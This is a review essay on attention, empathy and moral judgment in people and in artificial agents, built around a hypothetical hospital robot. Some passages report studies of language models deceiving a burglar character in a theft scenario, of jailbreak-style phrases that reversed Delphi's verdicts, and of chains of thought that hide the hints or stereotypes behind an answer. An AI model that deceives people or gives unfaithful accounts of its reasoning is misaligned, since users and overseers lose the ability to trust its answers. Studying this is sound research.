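A similar model can describe moral judgments that involve no money. In *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation*, Zhu, Grueschow and colleagues (2026) scanned people's brains while they compared pairs of pictures. In some blocks of trials, participants chose the picture that showed the worse moral violation, and in others they chose the one that covered more of the background. Participants had rated the severity of each violation beforehand, so the researchers could make either choice easy or hard by pairing pictures that differed a lot or only a little.

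The researchers compared four versions of the drift-diffusion model, a common evidence accumulation model. The same version fitted both kinds of choice best. In it, the drift rate, which is the average speed at which evidence builds up, is lower when the two pictures are closer together, and the threshold stays constant. People who were cautious in one task also tended to be cautious in the other, with a correlation of 0.54 between their thresholds.

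Their brains nevertheless handled the two tasks differently. No region responded significantly to the difficulty of both kinds of choice. In the right temporoparietal junction, towards the back of the brain, activity in one part rose as moral choices got harder, while activity in a neighbouring part fell as size judgments got harder.

The shared model gives some support to Wallach and colleagues' view that moral decisions can use general mechanisms, at least for the final comparison between options. But it takes the severity ratings as input, so it does not explain how anyone recognises a serious wrong in a picture. A moral choice counts as "correct" if it agrees with the participant's own earlier ratings. Zhu and colleagues did not include gaze in any of the four versions, so their results provide little evidence on whether attention affects moral judgments of this kind.

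### Does attention pick out what matters morally?

In trolley problems and dictator games, participants already know what is at stake. In ordinary life, people first have to notice that there is a moral question. The philosopher Lawrence Blum imagined two seated passengers, John and Joan, on a subway train where a woman is standing with heavy shopping bags. John sees her but pays little attention, while Joan notices that she is uncomfortable and so has a reason to offer her seat. John misses that reason, even though he may care about other people's comfort as much as Joan does.

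To explain this difference, Vance and Werner (2022) propose in *Attentional Moral Perception* that perceptual attention tends to pick out morally relevant features, such as a wince of pain, and that changing what people attend to can change their moral judgments and decisions. Joan, for example, sees a strained face and two heavy bags, which make offering the seat kind. Vance and Werner do not claim that anyone literally sees wrongness.

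Teoh and colleagues' experiment with forced first looks supports the second claim well. For the first, Vance and Werner cite a study in which Gantman and Van Bavel flashed words on a screen for about a twentieth of a second. Participants identified moral words such as "hero" and "justice" more often than non-moral words of similar length and frequency. In another study, Anderson and colleagues showed a different face to each eye, which makes people see the two faces alternately. Participants saw a face for longer if they had earlier seen it with a description of bad behaviour, such as throwing a chair at a classmate.

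Toribio (2024), in *Seeing Wrongness*, argues that these results owe more to memory than to perception. Firestone and Scholl repeated the word experiment with words about fashion and transport, and these were also easier to identify than unrelated words. This is probably because reading one word makes related words easier to recognise, as "doctor" does for "nurse". People also remember negative information better, which could explain the results with faces without any special sensitivity to morality. The objection seems serious for the word study, but it matters less to an engineer, who needs the robot to notice the right things, whether through vision or memory.

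Another of Vance and Werner's examples shows how easily attention can be misdirected. Hochman and colleagues asked people to say which side of a screen had more dots. On some trials they paid for accuracy, and on others they paid more for choosing a particular side, which tempted people to cheat. When tempted, participants looked less at the dots that would have revealed the right answer. Vance and Werner reasonably treat this as evidence that attention affects moral conduct, and they accept that people often miss what matters. But self-interest seems to have guided the participants' attention at least as much as their morals did.

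Toribio therefore asks what drives attention. The answer draws on Jessie Munton's idea of a salience structure, the pattern that makes some information come to mind more easily than other information. On Munton's view, some prejudice is a salience structure built around categories such as race or gender. Someone might sincerely believe in equality and still keep noticing a colleague's accent while missing the colleague's argument. A good person's salience structure would instead bring morally important information to mind.

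Hutton (2023), in *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can*, grants that attention helps people notice and describe a situation accurately, but denies that it enables them to know what is right. Seeing that the woman is uncomfortable does not by itself establish that anyone should stand up. The gaze model has the same gap, because looking has no effect without a value weight, which must come from elsewhere.

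Hutton's main example is Leo Tolstoy, who as a young man believed that executions could be justified if they served human progress. Tolstoy then watched one in Paris, heard the heads drop into the box, and concluded that no theory of progress could justify it. He already knew what a guillotine did, and a friend mentioning it in an argument would not have changed his mind. Hutton concludes that Tolstoy's new moral belief came from emotions such as horror rather than from closer attention to the facts.

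Attention could explain more of this than Hutton allows. People can know a fact but give it little weight while thinking about something else, just as the chooser's own cost shrinks to 0.3 when they look away from it. An execution makes it hard to think about anything but the person being killed. Hutton's argument is stronger for what followed, because Tolstoy gave up the theory for good, not just while he was watching.

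According to Hutton, an emotion also draws a person's attention to its object and holds it there while they learn more, and what they learn can change the emotion. Anger at an insult may fade when the person notices the speaker's wry smile and realises that the insult was a joke. If affective empathy works this way, it would lead people to examine another person's situation without fixing their final judgment of it. But this depends on having suitable emotions, and Hutton accepts that some people's emotions draw their attention to things that do not matter.

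### A moral saliency map for machines

*The Virtuous Machine* (Berberich and Diepold, 2018) had already suggested a way to give a machine this kind of attention. Robots with cameras often use a saliency map, which scores each part of an image by how much it stands out, and they examine the highest-scoring parts first. A red patch or a line at an odd angle scores highly. The paper proposes adding moral features to the map. For example, when an elderly woman boards a bus, her arrival raises the score, and the score rises further if there are no free seats, so the machine would need a way to determine that it should check the seats.

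They describe two ways to produce the scores. In the "bottom-up" method, a designer or a learning process gives each feature a number, and the machine adds the numbers up. For the hospital robot, a cry might add 0.4 to a door's score, and it might add another 0.3 if no nurse is nearby. Emotions would supply some of these numbers. An emotion of care, for example, would draw the machine to the elderly passenger without it having to work out why she needs a seat more than others do.

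In the "top-down" method, the machine learns from experience. Engineers already train visual attention on records of where people looked in large sets of images, and Berberich and Diepold suggest something similar for morality. The machine could also learn from being thanked for giving up its seat, or from watching people of good character. Berberich and Diepold admit that a machine trained this way could hardly give reasons for what it noticed.

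They did not build or test such a system. Training on human gaze would also copy human priorities, and Teoh and colleagues' hurried participants looked first at their own money. Engineers would need to record the gaze of people who are better than average at noticing others.

Berberich and Diepold use a high score on the map both to direct attention and to show that a situation calls for action, and they want emotions to supply an urge to act. A patient shouting about cold tea might then get help before a patient who is quietly losing consciousness. It would be safer to use the score only to choose what the robot examines first, and to use a separate calculation to choose how it responds.

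### The case against empathy

Bloom mainly objects that affective empathy is narrow. People easily feel for a baby who has fallen down a well, but struggle to feel anything for the billions of people whom climate change will harm. The American Scholar's review of *Against Empathy* retells another of Bloom's examples, in which well-wishers sent millions of dollars' worth of gifts to the survivors of the shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School. Empathy also favours people who resemble us. The introduction to Bloom's Carnegie Council talk, *Against Empathy* (2016), adds that empathy can lead to violence and cruelty, presumably because feeling for a victim can make people want to hurt whoever they blame.

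Yale Alumni Magazine's *The dark side of empathy* reports that Bloom recommends compassion, a more distant love and concern for others, instead of empathy. Some critics replied that compassion and empathy occur together, which Bloom called "almost surely mistaken" in a final response in Boston Review. If Bloom is right, engineers could build a robot to promote patients' welfare without simulating their pain.

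Prinz goes further in an article also called *Against Empathy* (2011) and denies that moral judgment needs empathy at all. People condemn things out of anger, disgust or guilt, and Prinz thinks these emotions are the real basis of morality. Haidt's story about the siblings fits this well, since most people condemn them although the story has no victim to empathise with. Prinz considers concern somewhat more useful than empathy, but still of limited use.

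The philosopher Antti Kauppinen (2013), in *Empathy, Emotion Regulation, and Moral Judgment*, replies that the critics have shown only that raw empathy is unreliable. People can regulate their emotions, for example by asking how the matter would look to someone who knew neither side, and empathy corrected in this way could improve their judgment. *Why Does Empathy Matter for Morality?* (2019) objects that Prinz looks only at judgment, though morality requires more than judgment. John, for instance, would probably agree that people should give up their seats to those who need them more, but he lacks the habit of noticing when someone does.

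Both replies are reasonable, though neither refutes Bloom's examples. Regulation can correct what people feel about the baby in the well, but it helps less with people they never think of, because there is no feeling to correct.

### If reasoning sets the weights

A designer might hope to keep the benefits of empathy and avoid its bias by letting it affect only what the robot notices. The robot would then use reasoning to decide how much each interest counts.

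Suppose the robot can bring a nurse to only one of two patients. One is crying over a sprained wrist, a need of 3. The other is silent, but their drip has stopped, a need of 8. If empathy triples the weight of a crying patient's need, the wrist scores 9 and the robot chooses the wrong patient, even though it knows about both. If empathy only draws the robot's attention to the crying patient, and reasoning then gives equal weight to equal needs, the robot chooses the patient with the stopped drip, provided it has noticed them. If it hasn't, it brings the nurse to the crying patient, just as it would if it had given the silent patient's need a weight of zero.

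Teoh and colleagues' results are encouraging because it hardly mattered which amount people saw first when they had time. But the screen always showed both amounts, and a robot isn't given a complete list of the people it might affect. Attention is also subject to some of the biases that Bloom finds in empathy. In a dictator game that Vance and Werner describe, Rahal and colleagues found that people looked up less information and gave less when their partner belonged to another group.

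The robot therefore needs a way to find people without relying on empathy. It could check the condition of every patient on the ward before choosing, or as many as it has time for. Empathy could add patients to the list of those to check or move them up it, but the robot should not stop checking because it hears one patient cry loudly. Reasoning can also direct empathy, since people can choose to imagine how somebody else feels. A nurse who hears one patient crying can think about the patients too ill to call out.

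The designer would also have to stop attention from influencing the weights. Attention and weights are hard to separate in people. With weights of 1 and 0.4 and no discount, the chooser in the earlier example would get −4 + 3.2 = −0.8 and refuse the offer wherever they looked. When they accepted it after a long look at the other person's gain, they acted against their own weights. A robot could avoid this by removing the discount once it had finished its list.

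Whether that would be an improvement depends on the weights. Someone who thinks the other person's gain should count as much as the chooser's cost would accept the offer, since the gain of 8 is more than the cost of 4, and would say that the long look had made up for a selfish weight. Removing the discount would also remove this correction. Reasoning can produce bad weights too. A hospital might decide, after careful thought, to count its paying patients double. A patient's family could at least find that rule and object to it, but to find out whom the robot had overlooked, they would have to compare its list with everyone on the ward that night.

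## Artificial agents with empathy built in

Researchers have built small artificial agents that take account of others by imagining themselves in the other's position, adding the other's expected outcomes to their own, copying the other's pain, or using the same internal signals for themselves and the other. In most of these agents, empathy determines how much another's interests count, but none uses it to find out whose interests are at stake.

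### Changing places with a cat

Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, started from the golden rule, which tells people to treat others as they would like to be treated. Their agent extends the deep Q-network, a neural network for model-free learning. It constructs a version of the scene in which it and another agent have swapped places, then uses its own learned values to estimate how good the other's position would be. It does this without a model of the other agent's mind.

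A second network learns the values that the agent acts on. After each step, its training target is

*β* · *y* + (1 − *β*) · *γ* · max *Q*(swapped scene, *a*)

Here *y* is the agent's own reward plus the value of what it can do next, and the last term is the value of the best action *a* from the other's position. The discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The selfishness parameter *β* sets how much the agent weighs its own interests against the other's, from considering almost only the other when *β* is near 0 to ignoring the other when *β* is 1.

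Suppose the hospital robot once tipped over and now values lying on the floor at −8. Carrying on with its delivery is worth 5 to the robot but leaves the patient on the floor. Calling a nurse is worth 3 to the robot and puts the patient in a position the robot values at 2. These values already include discounting. If the robot weights its own reward by *β* and the patient's position by 1 − *β*, carrying on scores 5*β* − 8(1 − *β*) and calling scores 3*β* + 2(1 − *β*). The robot therefore calls if *β* is below about 0.83.

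In the first test, a robot shared a grid with a cat that moved at random. The robot earned a point for each step it stayed in working order, and in a collision, whichever of them was above or to the right harmed the other. The cat was the only danger on the grid, so a selfish robot did well by running it over. As Bussmann and colleagues lowered *β*, the robot harmed the cat less often but learned more slowly. The less selfish robots eventually learned to survive without harming the cat. An ordinary agent with a penalty of 100 for each harm also learned to avoid harming it, but its designers had to anticipate the cat.

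In the second test, a robot and a randomly moving human collected nine batteries. The first battery was worth 1 to whoever took it, and each additional one was worth 0.1 less. The ordinary agent hoarded the batteries. The division was most equal when *β* was 0.5, and at 0.25 the robot took fewer than the human.

Both tests relied on hand-written code that located the other agent and redrew the scene from its position, even when that agent was outside the robot's field of view. Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge that a real robot would have to learn to do this.

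### Predicting a partner and caring about one

Active inference is an approach to modeling minds in which an agent keeps a model of what causes its observations and updates its beliefs to fit those observations. The agent prefers actions with low expected free energy, which is lower when the agent expects an action to bring about outcomes it wants or give it useful information.

In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) used this approach to separate predicting what a partner will do from caring what happens to the partner. Their agent represents its partner with the same kind of model it uses for itself, but with different settings. It keeps many guesses about how inclined the partner is to cooperate, how strongly it responds to the agent's moves, how consistent it is, and how much it cares about others. The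 agent gives more weight to guesses that predict the partner's moves well. When the guesses disagree, it relies more on a simpler prediction based on payoffs and past play.

The agent then evaluates each of its possible moves from both sides:

*G*(social) = (1 − *λ*) · *G*(self) + *λ* · *G*(other)

In these simulations, each *G* on the right is the expected payoff with its sign reversed, so lower is better. The empathy parameter *λ* runs from 0, where only the agent's own payoff counts, to 1, where only the partner's does. An agent learning about its partner also gets a bonus for moves that should reveal how much the partner cares about others. Albarracin and colleagues use "empathy" to mean concern, and their agents do not share feelings.

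The agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma for 100 rounds. Two players who cooperate get 3 each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Against a cooperating partner, cooperating costs the agent 2 and gives the partner 3. Against a defecting partner, it costs 1 and gives 4. If the agent expects cooperation with probability *q*, the advantage of cooperating is therefore

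5*λ* − 1 − *q*

If we ignore the information bonus and some randomness in the choice, an agent that looks one round ahead defects whenever *λ* is below 0.2 and cooperates whenever it is above 0.4. The prediction affects the choice only when *λ* is between those values.

The August 2026 version, which includes corrected analyses, compares three kinds of agent. The first two had a *λ* of 0, but the first used only the simple prediction, while the second learned about its partner. The third also learned about its partner and had a *λ* of 0.6. Pairs of the first kind almost never cooperated, and neither did pairs of the second. Pairs of the third kind cooperated in 95% of rounds. In this comparison, better prediction did not produce cooperation without concern for the partner.

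Learning about the partner did increase cooperation at intermediate levels of concern. When both agents had a *λ* of 0.4, they cooperated in 53% of rounds with learning and 29% without it. At 0.5, they cooperated in 83% of rounds with or without learning.

Concern also left the agent open to exploitation. Paired with either kind of self-interested agent, the empathic agent kept cooperating while its partner defected, and earned 4.99 less per round than its partner, out of a largest possible gap of 5. In a separate test against a partner that always defected, it predicted the defections almost perfectly and still cooperated. It cooperated because, with a *λ* of 0.6, the advantage of cooperating is 2 − *q*, which is at least 1 whatever the agent predicts. Albarracin and colleagues suggest letting *λ* depend on how much the partner seems to care, but they have not yet built this into the model.

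Cooperation can also come from foresight. Against a partner that copied its last move, an agent with a *λ* of 0.3 cooperated in 47% of rounds when it looked one round ahead and in 95% when it looked two rounds ahead. Its concern for its partner was the same in both cases, but looking further ahead let it account for the later benefit of cooperating. Malice is also hard to detect in this game, because agents that valued their partner's losses defected in every round and purely self-interested agents defected in 99.9% of rounds.

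Albarracin and colleagues accept that any design that separates prediction from valuation should give similar results. In their view, active inference adds a common measure for the agent's own outcomes, the partner's outcomes and the value of information.

### Sharing pain

An agent needs something like feelings of its own to have affective empathy. *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task* (Feng, Zeng and Lu, 2022) describes agents with an artificial form of pain. Each agent predicts where its next move will take it. Hitting a dangerous object damages its controls, so that a command to go right sends it left. The gap between its predicted and actual positions puts the agent into a pain state, and it turns red, as a person might cry out.

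The agent learns to recognise pain in others by observing itself. When it is in pain, its emotion neurons activate the movement neurons that turn it red, and 200 milliseconds later its perception neurons respond to the colour. Training strengthens the connections between neurons that are active together. Afterwards, the sight of another red agent activates some of the same movement neurons and, through them, the pain neurons. Feng and colleagues call these movement neurons mirror neurons, after brain cells that respond both when an animal acts and when it sees another do the same. Other neurons respond only when the agent itself acts, so it can tell its own pain from another agent's.

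In the rescue task, one agent waits in a safe zone with a switch while its companion explores a danger zone, gets hurt and turns red. The switch opens a passage to safety, but the companion cannot reach the switch. The first agent shares the companion's pain until the companion recovers, and through reinforcement learning it comes to go to the switch as soon as possible.

The design can therefore produce a rescue. But the results include no run without the empathy connections, so they do not show how much the mirror neurons contributed. Shared pain is also a risky motive because an agent can end its distress by leaving, though the rescue task seems to have offered no way to leave.

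### Similar signals for self and other

Feng and colleagues designed their network so that mirror neurons would form. Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, looked for similar patterns in small networks that were not designed to produce them. In Wyrick's game, Frog and Toad hop along a track, and a character that runs out of energy gets stuck. The track moves on only if both keep going. Frog can spend one unit of energy to give Toad two. A program labelled the best move for Frog in about six million positions, and the networks learned to reproduce its choices.

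Wyrick measured how much each neuron's activity rose when Frog was stuck and when Toad was stuck, and used the smaller rise as the neuron's score. One neuron's activity averaged 0.005 when neither was stuck, 0.048 when Frog was and 0.040 when Toad was, so its score was 0.035. A neuron that responded only to Toad would score zero or less. In the training run that Wyrick plots, the average score peaked early and then fell as the network got better at the game, which suggests that skilled play depended more on telling the two characters apart.

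Wyrick then traced the strongest connections in a network that chose the labelled move 92% of the time. The mirror-like neurons fed mainly into leaping ahead, which protects Frog. Neurons that responded specifically to Toad's distress fed into helping. A third pathway combined both kinds of neuron and also led to helping. Wyrick interprets this pathway as a counterpart of affective empathy, but did not switch any neurons off to see whether Frog would stop helping.

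The mirror-like neurons may simply have been responding to the number 9, which the game used for a stuck character, whether Frog or Toad. It used 4 or 5 for a hopping one. A neuron that responded to 9s would look like a mirror neuron, and it would respond more when both characters were stuck, as Wyrick's mirror-like neurons did. The networks would also have learned to help with or without anything like empathy, because the labels included helping.

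Another approach is to train an existing model to represent itself and others in similar ways. There is some encouraging evidence for this from people. According to *Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress*, brain responses to one's own pain and to a stranger's pain are more alike in people who have made personal sacrifices to help others than in other people.

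Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, tried this with language models in order to reduce deception. They gave each model pairs of prompts. In one, the model planned to steal an object and had to suggest a room to itself. In the other, a character called Bob planned the theft and the model had to suggest a room to him. They compared the model's internal activations *a* for the two prompts at one layer, and trained the model to reduce the average squared difference:

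loss = (1/*n*) · Σ (*a*(self) − *a*(other))²

In the main test, the model and Bob, a burglar, both try to get an expensive object. Bob doesn't know which room it is in, so he asks the model, which has that information. The model's answer counts as deception if it sends him to the room with a cheap object.

| Model | Deceptive answers before training | When asked to be honest | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
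| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

The effect carried over to a treasure-hunt story for the two larger models, which stopped deceiving altogether, but the smallest model still deceived 99.7% of the time. The larger models' scores on a test of general ability fell slightly, from 8.8 to 8.4 and from 9.0 to 8.5.

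Carauleanu and colleagues also trained a simulated agent that earned rewards for luring a follower into a trap. Training with a similar loss made the agent move much like one with no reason to deceive, although deception still earned it rewards.

The effects are large, but it is less clear that greater overlap caused them. In Gemma, the difference between self and other did not change across one type of layer, and the researchers found a reduction only when they looked at another type. They also compared their method with asking the model to be honest, but not with ordinary training on honest answers.

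Another problem is that Bob wants the same object as the model. A model that answered as if it were choosing a room for itself would name the room with the expensive object, and its answer would count as honest. The researchers did check that the models could still tell their own beliefs from Bob's. When the two had seen an object in different places, the models correctly said where Bob thought it was at least 95% of the time. But that test didn't cover what Bob wants. Having Bob ask for the cheap object would be more revealing, because a model that had only learned to treat him as itself might send him to the wrong room.

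### Assuming that others are like oneself

Any agent that infers others' interests from its own can make the same error. Bussmann and colleagues note that a robot may get a reward for plugging itself into a wall, while a cat would not. A robot that imagined changing places with a cat beside a socket could therefore conclude that the cat was well off. An agent can also miss needs that it does not have. The hospital robot has never felt embarrassed, so when it imagines being a patient washed by a nurse, it sees no harm in an open door.

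Giving the other person more weight can lead the robot to do more harm. Suppose the robot loses time worth 1 by entering the patient's room. It values company at 3, because others free it when it gets stuck, so it assumes that the patient would also gain 3 from a visit, but the patient would actually lose 6. With *β* at 0.9, entering scores 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 3 = −0.6, and the robot stays out. With *β* at 0.5, entering scores 1, so the robot goes in and the patient loses 6.

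The active-inference agent learns how its partner behaves, but it takes the partner's payoffs from the game's payoff table. If the partner wanted something that the table left out, the agent could predict every move and still promote the wrong outcomes. Albarracin and colleagues list their reliance on similar models as a limitation. Feng and colleagues' agent has a related problem. It recognises pain by the colour that it turns when it is in pain itself, so it would probably miss pain in a companion that turned a different colour.

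Bussmann and colleagues suggest sharing only bad experiences such as physical damage, which are more likely to be bad for everyone, or letting others signal when the agent has harmed them. The agent could also infer what others want from what they do. Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016), in *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, describe one way to do this. The robot uses a model *G* that predicts the behaviour *B* of somebody with goals *φ* in situation *s*:

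*B* = *G*(*s*, *φ*)

The robot then looks for the goals that best explain the behaviour it sees. If a patient keeps stretching towards a glass of water, wanting the glass explains the movement better than avoiding or ignoring it. The robot can conclude that moving the glass closer would help, although it has no use for water itself.

Behaviour can also mislead the robot about what a patient needs. A patient with diabetes may reach for a sugary dessert, but the robot can talk to that patient. An unconscious patient does not reach for anything, so to help, the robot needs general knowledge of what people need, which it cannot get from its own experience or from watching the patient.

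### What an attentional version would need

All these agents start with information about the other that a hospital robot would have to look for.

| System | What the agent receives about the other | How the other affects its choice |
|---|---|---|
| Bussmann and colleagues | Position, even when out of sight | Weight of 1 − *β* |
| Albarracin and colleagues | Every past move and all payoffs | Weight of *λ* |
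| Feng and colleagues | The companion's colour | Its pain becomes the agent's own |
| Wyrick | The state of the game, including who is stuck | Connections learned from labelled moves |
| Carauleanu and colleagues (language models) | A description of what Bob wants | Representations shared with the self |

The first two systems explicitly represent empathy as a value weight. The third comes close, because another's pain matters to the agent in the same way as its own. The last two have no separate weight for a designer to adjust, but neither has to search for anyone in need.

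To guide its attention by empathy, an agent would first need a setting where it could miss something. For example, Bussmann and colleagues could limit the place-swapping to what the robot has seen and make the robot choose where to look. The robot would also need a rough signal of where to look before it had worked out what anybody needed. The moral saliency map was one proposal for such a signal, and Balkenius and colleagues outlined another but had not built it.

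The model represents an emotional state with four quantities: hope, fear, frustration when something good fails to happen, and relief when something bad fails to happen. Hope and relief add to the value of a situation, while fear and frustration subtract from it. A separate calculation gives the level of arousal, which can determine how much attention the situation gets.

Suppose a patient is taking their first steps after an operation, and the robot's hope is 0.5 and its fear 0.6. The value is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. If all four quantities raise arousal equally, arousal is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. For a routine delivery with a hope of 0.3, value and arousal are both 0.3. The robot should watch the patient because arousal is higher, even though hope and fear nearly cancel out in the value.

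Arousal would still favour patients who cry loudly. The information bonus in active inference, which currently rewards the agent for learning how much its partner cares about others, could help. If a designer extended the bonus to learning how the partner is doing, the robot would have a reason to check on a patient it had not heard from all night.

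## Immediate and reasoned moral answers in language models

A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It can answer a moral question immediately or first write a chain of thought, which is text it produces before its answer. Many commercial models have a setting that turns the chain of thought on or off, so researchers can ask the same network the same question both ways. This comparison is harder to make with people, who may deliberate even when an experimenter tells them to answer intuitively.

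### One network, short and long answers

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of how immediate and reasoned answers in language models resemble intuition and deliberation. The theory is about people, and it proposes that a person has something like a language model in the brain, which produces behaviour by predicting what someone like them would do in a situation like the current one. In this theory, an intuition is an immediate continuation or a very short chain of thought, and deliberation is a long chain.

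A well-known puzzle illustrates the difference between immediate and reasoned answers. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The first answer that comes to mind is that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Someone who writes out both conditions gets the correct answer, 5 cents.

Leibo and colleagues apply the same idea to norms. People follow implicit norms, such as how close to stand to a stranger, without being able to state them exactly. In the theory, the network stores these norms in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An explicit norm, such as a new hospital regulation, affects behaviour only when the person recalls it and keeps it in mind. With enough repetition, it can become implicit.

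The effect of a chain of thought can be written in terms of probabilities. Let *q* be the question, *v* a verdict and *c* a possible chain. A model that answers at once chooses *v* with some probability *P*(*v* | *q*). A model that reasons first chooses it with probability

Σ *P*(*c* | *q*) · *P*(*v* | *q*, *c*)

where the sum runs over all the chains it might write. Suppose a language model controls the hospital robot and, answering at once, would enter the patient's room with a probability of 0.3. When it reasons, 60% of its chains consider that the patient may have fallen, and it then enters with a probability of 0.9. The other 40% dwell on privacy, and it then enters with a probability of 0.1. Overall, it enters with a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. Reasoning has nearly doubled the figure without changing a single weight.

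On this theory, people feel torn when the network gives substantial probability to incompatible answers. A designer could therefore have a robot reason at length whenever the probabilities of its immediate answers are close to even. This rule would miss confident mistakes, such as a model giving the wrong answer "10 cents" a probability of 0.95.

The parallel with human intuition and reasoning is limited because one network produces both immediate and reasoned answers. In Cushman's proposal, intuition learns the values of actions, while reasoning learns their effects. A language model has no such division. Its immediate answer may depend on an action's effects, and a long chain of reasoning may only repeat a slogan. The length of an answer therefore doesn't show what kind of process produced it.

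Leibo and colleagues would accept much of this objection, since they also doubt that people have two separate systems. They point out that practice can make even logical reasoning automatic. The objection applies more to anyone who treats the difference between a language model's short and long answers as support for Greene's theory.

On their account of mental load, holding digits in memory should keep interrupting a long chain of reasoning, so that people fall back on implicit norms. They cite Greene's load experiment in support, but load did not change people's answers there or in Tinghög and colleagues' larger study. A defender could reply that people's answers to trolley problems already come from implicit norms. The theory could then fit either result, unless there were a way to identify before the experiment which norms are implicit.

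### Delphi: verdicts without reasons

Liwei Jiang, Yejin Choi and colleagues released Delphi, the model trained on crowd workers' judgments, in 2021. A user typed in a short description of an act, and Delphi immediately replied with only a verdict, such as "it's wrong" or "it's okay".

In the developers' first evaluation, human judges accepted up to 92% of Delphi's answers, compared with 52% for GPT-3, a general language model that was given no examples to follow. Delphi's answers also depended partly on context, not simply on the word "killing". It called killing a bear wrong, accepted killing a bear to save your child, and rejected exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child.

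Members of the public soon found that they could reverse Delphi's verdicts by adding a pleasant phrase. For example, it approved of genocide "if it makes everybody happy". Such phrases presumably accompany acceptable acts much more often than atrocities, so a model trained on moral judgments can learn to rely on them. Because Delphi gave no reasons, users could not tell whether it had misunderstood the act or given too much weight to everybody's happiness.

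In a fuller account published in 2025, the team described Delphi as a system for predicting the judgments of people in the United States. They reported that it contained little knowledge of other cultures and had pervasive biases. They also argued for hybrid systems that would combine judgments learned from people with explicit moral principles. The principles could then overrule a verdict that depended on how the question was worded.

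### Switching the reasoning on

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models on 100 moral scenarios, including trolley problems, harmless taboo violations and current questions such as predictive policing. Each model judged every scenario three times with reasoning turned off, or as low as it would go, and three times with a light reasoning setting. It also labelled its own approach as utilitarian, deontological or one of four other options. The table shows how often each model's most common answer to a scenario changed between the two settings.

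| Model | Average reasoning tokens per answer | Verdict changed | Ethical label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Reasoning changed few verdicts, and some of those changes may be chance. Even at the same setting, a model's three verdicts disagreed on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios, and its three labels disagreed on 4 to 22. Taking the most common answer removes only some of this noise. Madur concludes that reasoning changes the label more often than the verdict. It did change more labels, but labels also varied more when the setting stayed the same, and a model had six to choose from.

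The models are hard to compare because the amount of reasoning they wrote varied so much. Qwen wrote 80 times as much as Claude. Models that wrote more did not always change more verdicts, since Gemini wrote far more than GPT-5.5 but changed fewer.

The models disagreed on 21 scenarios when they answered immediately. With reasoning, the average number of agreeing pairs of models on these scenarios rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten. Agreement on some of them would probably have risen on any second attempt, because Madur selected them for the models' initial disagreement, so the rise may not mean that reasoning helps models converge on hard questions. Overall agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, rose only from 0.78 to 0.79. It would have reached about 0.84 if the models had kept agreeing on the other 79 scenarios, so they must have started to disagree on some of those.

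Madur also tested whether irrelevant details changed the answers. In ten sets of three scenarios that differed only in features such as race or religion, DeepSeek gave inconsistent verdicts in three sets without reasoning and one with it, and GPT-5.5 went from two to one. Each model gave the same verdict to both versions of at least nine out of ten reworded scenarios, though Claude and DeepSeek went from ten to nine when they reasoned. These models seem more robust than Delphi, but Delphi's critics were trying to make it fail, and Madur's rewordings were not designed to do that.

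There is little sign that reasoning makes language models utilitarian. When they reasoned, DeepSeek chose the utilitarian label slightly more often, GPT-5.5 chose both that label and the deontological one more often, and the other three models hardly changed. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) sorted the reasons models gave in trolley-type dilemmas and found that their chains of thought leaned towards duties and rules. More capable models relied more on duties when the two groups of people were the same size, and more on consequences when one was larger. This makes sense because counting lives cannot settle a choice between equal groups. It also resembles what Ng and colleagues found in people, who became more sensitive to norms when they thought about reasons.

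### Whether the written reasons produce the verdict

A model's reasons might produce its verdict, or they might only defend a verdict it would have given anyway. Haidt raised this question about people, and in one respect it is easier to answer for a language model, because the model writes its text in order. Madur's prompt asked for the verdict first and then two or three sentences of reasoning, so when a model answered immediately, the reasoning came too late to affect the verdict.

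Models can also give different kinds of reasons before and after a choice. In the trolley study, the explanations they gave after choosing appealed more to consequences than their chains of thought did. A reader who saw only the explanations would have misunderstood how the models had reasoned, or at least what they had written while reasoning.

A language model can give its reasons before its answer and still leave out something that influenced the answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models questions about two people, with weak evidence against one of them, and then moved the evidence to the other person. A model that relied on the evidence should have changed its answer. Models sometimes chose the person who fitted a stereotype both times, and their explanations treated the evidence as important in one version and dismissed it in the other, without mentioning the stereotype.

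In a similar test in 2025, Anthropic researchers slipped hints about the right answer into questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, the chain of thought mentioned it only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek's R1. Most of the questions were not about morality, and both models are now old, but a moral reason could be incomplete in the same way. For example, the robot's chain of thought might cite a possible fall as the reason for stopping, even though the robot would have driven past the door if its next delivery had been late.

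Researchers can test a stated reason by editing the model's chain of thought. If they delete the sentence about the fall and the robot enters just as often, that sentence did not affect the decision. If the robot now drives past, the sentence made a difference, though it might still be part of an argument that the model constructed to reach an answer it was already likely to give.

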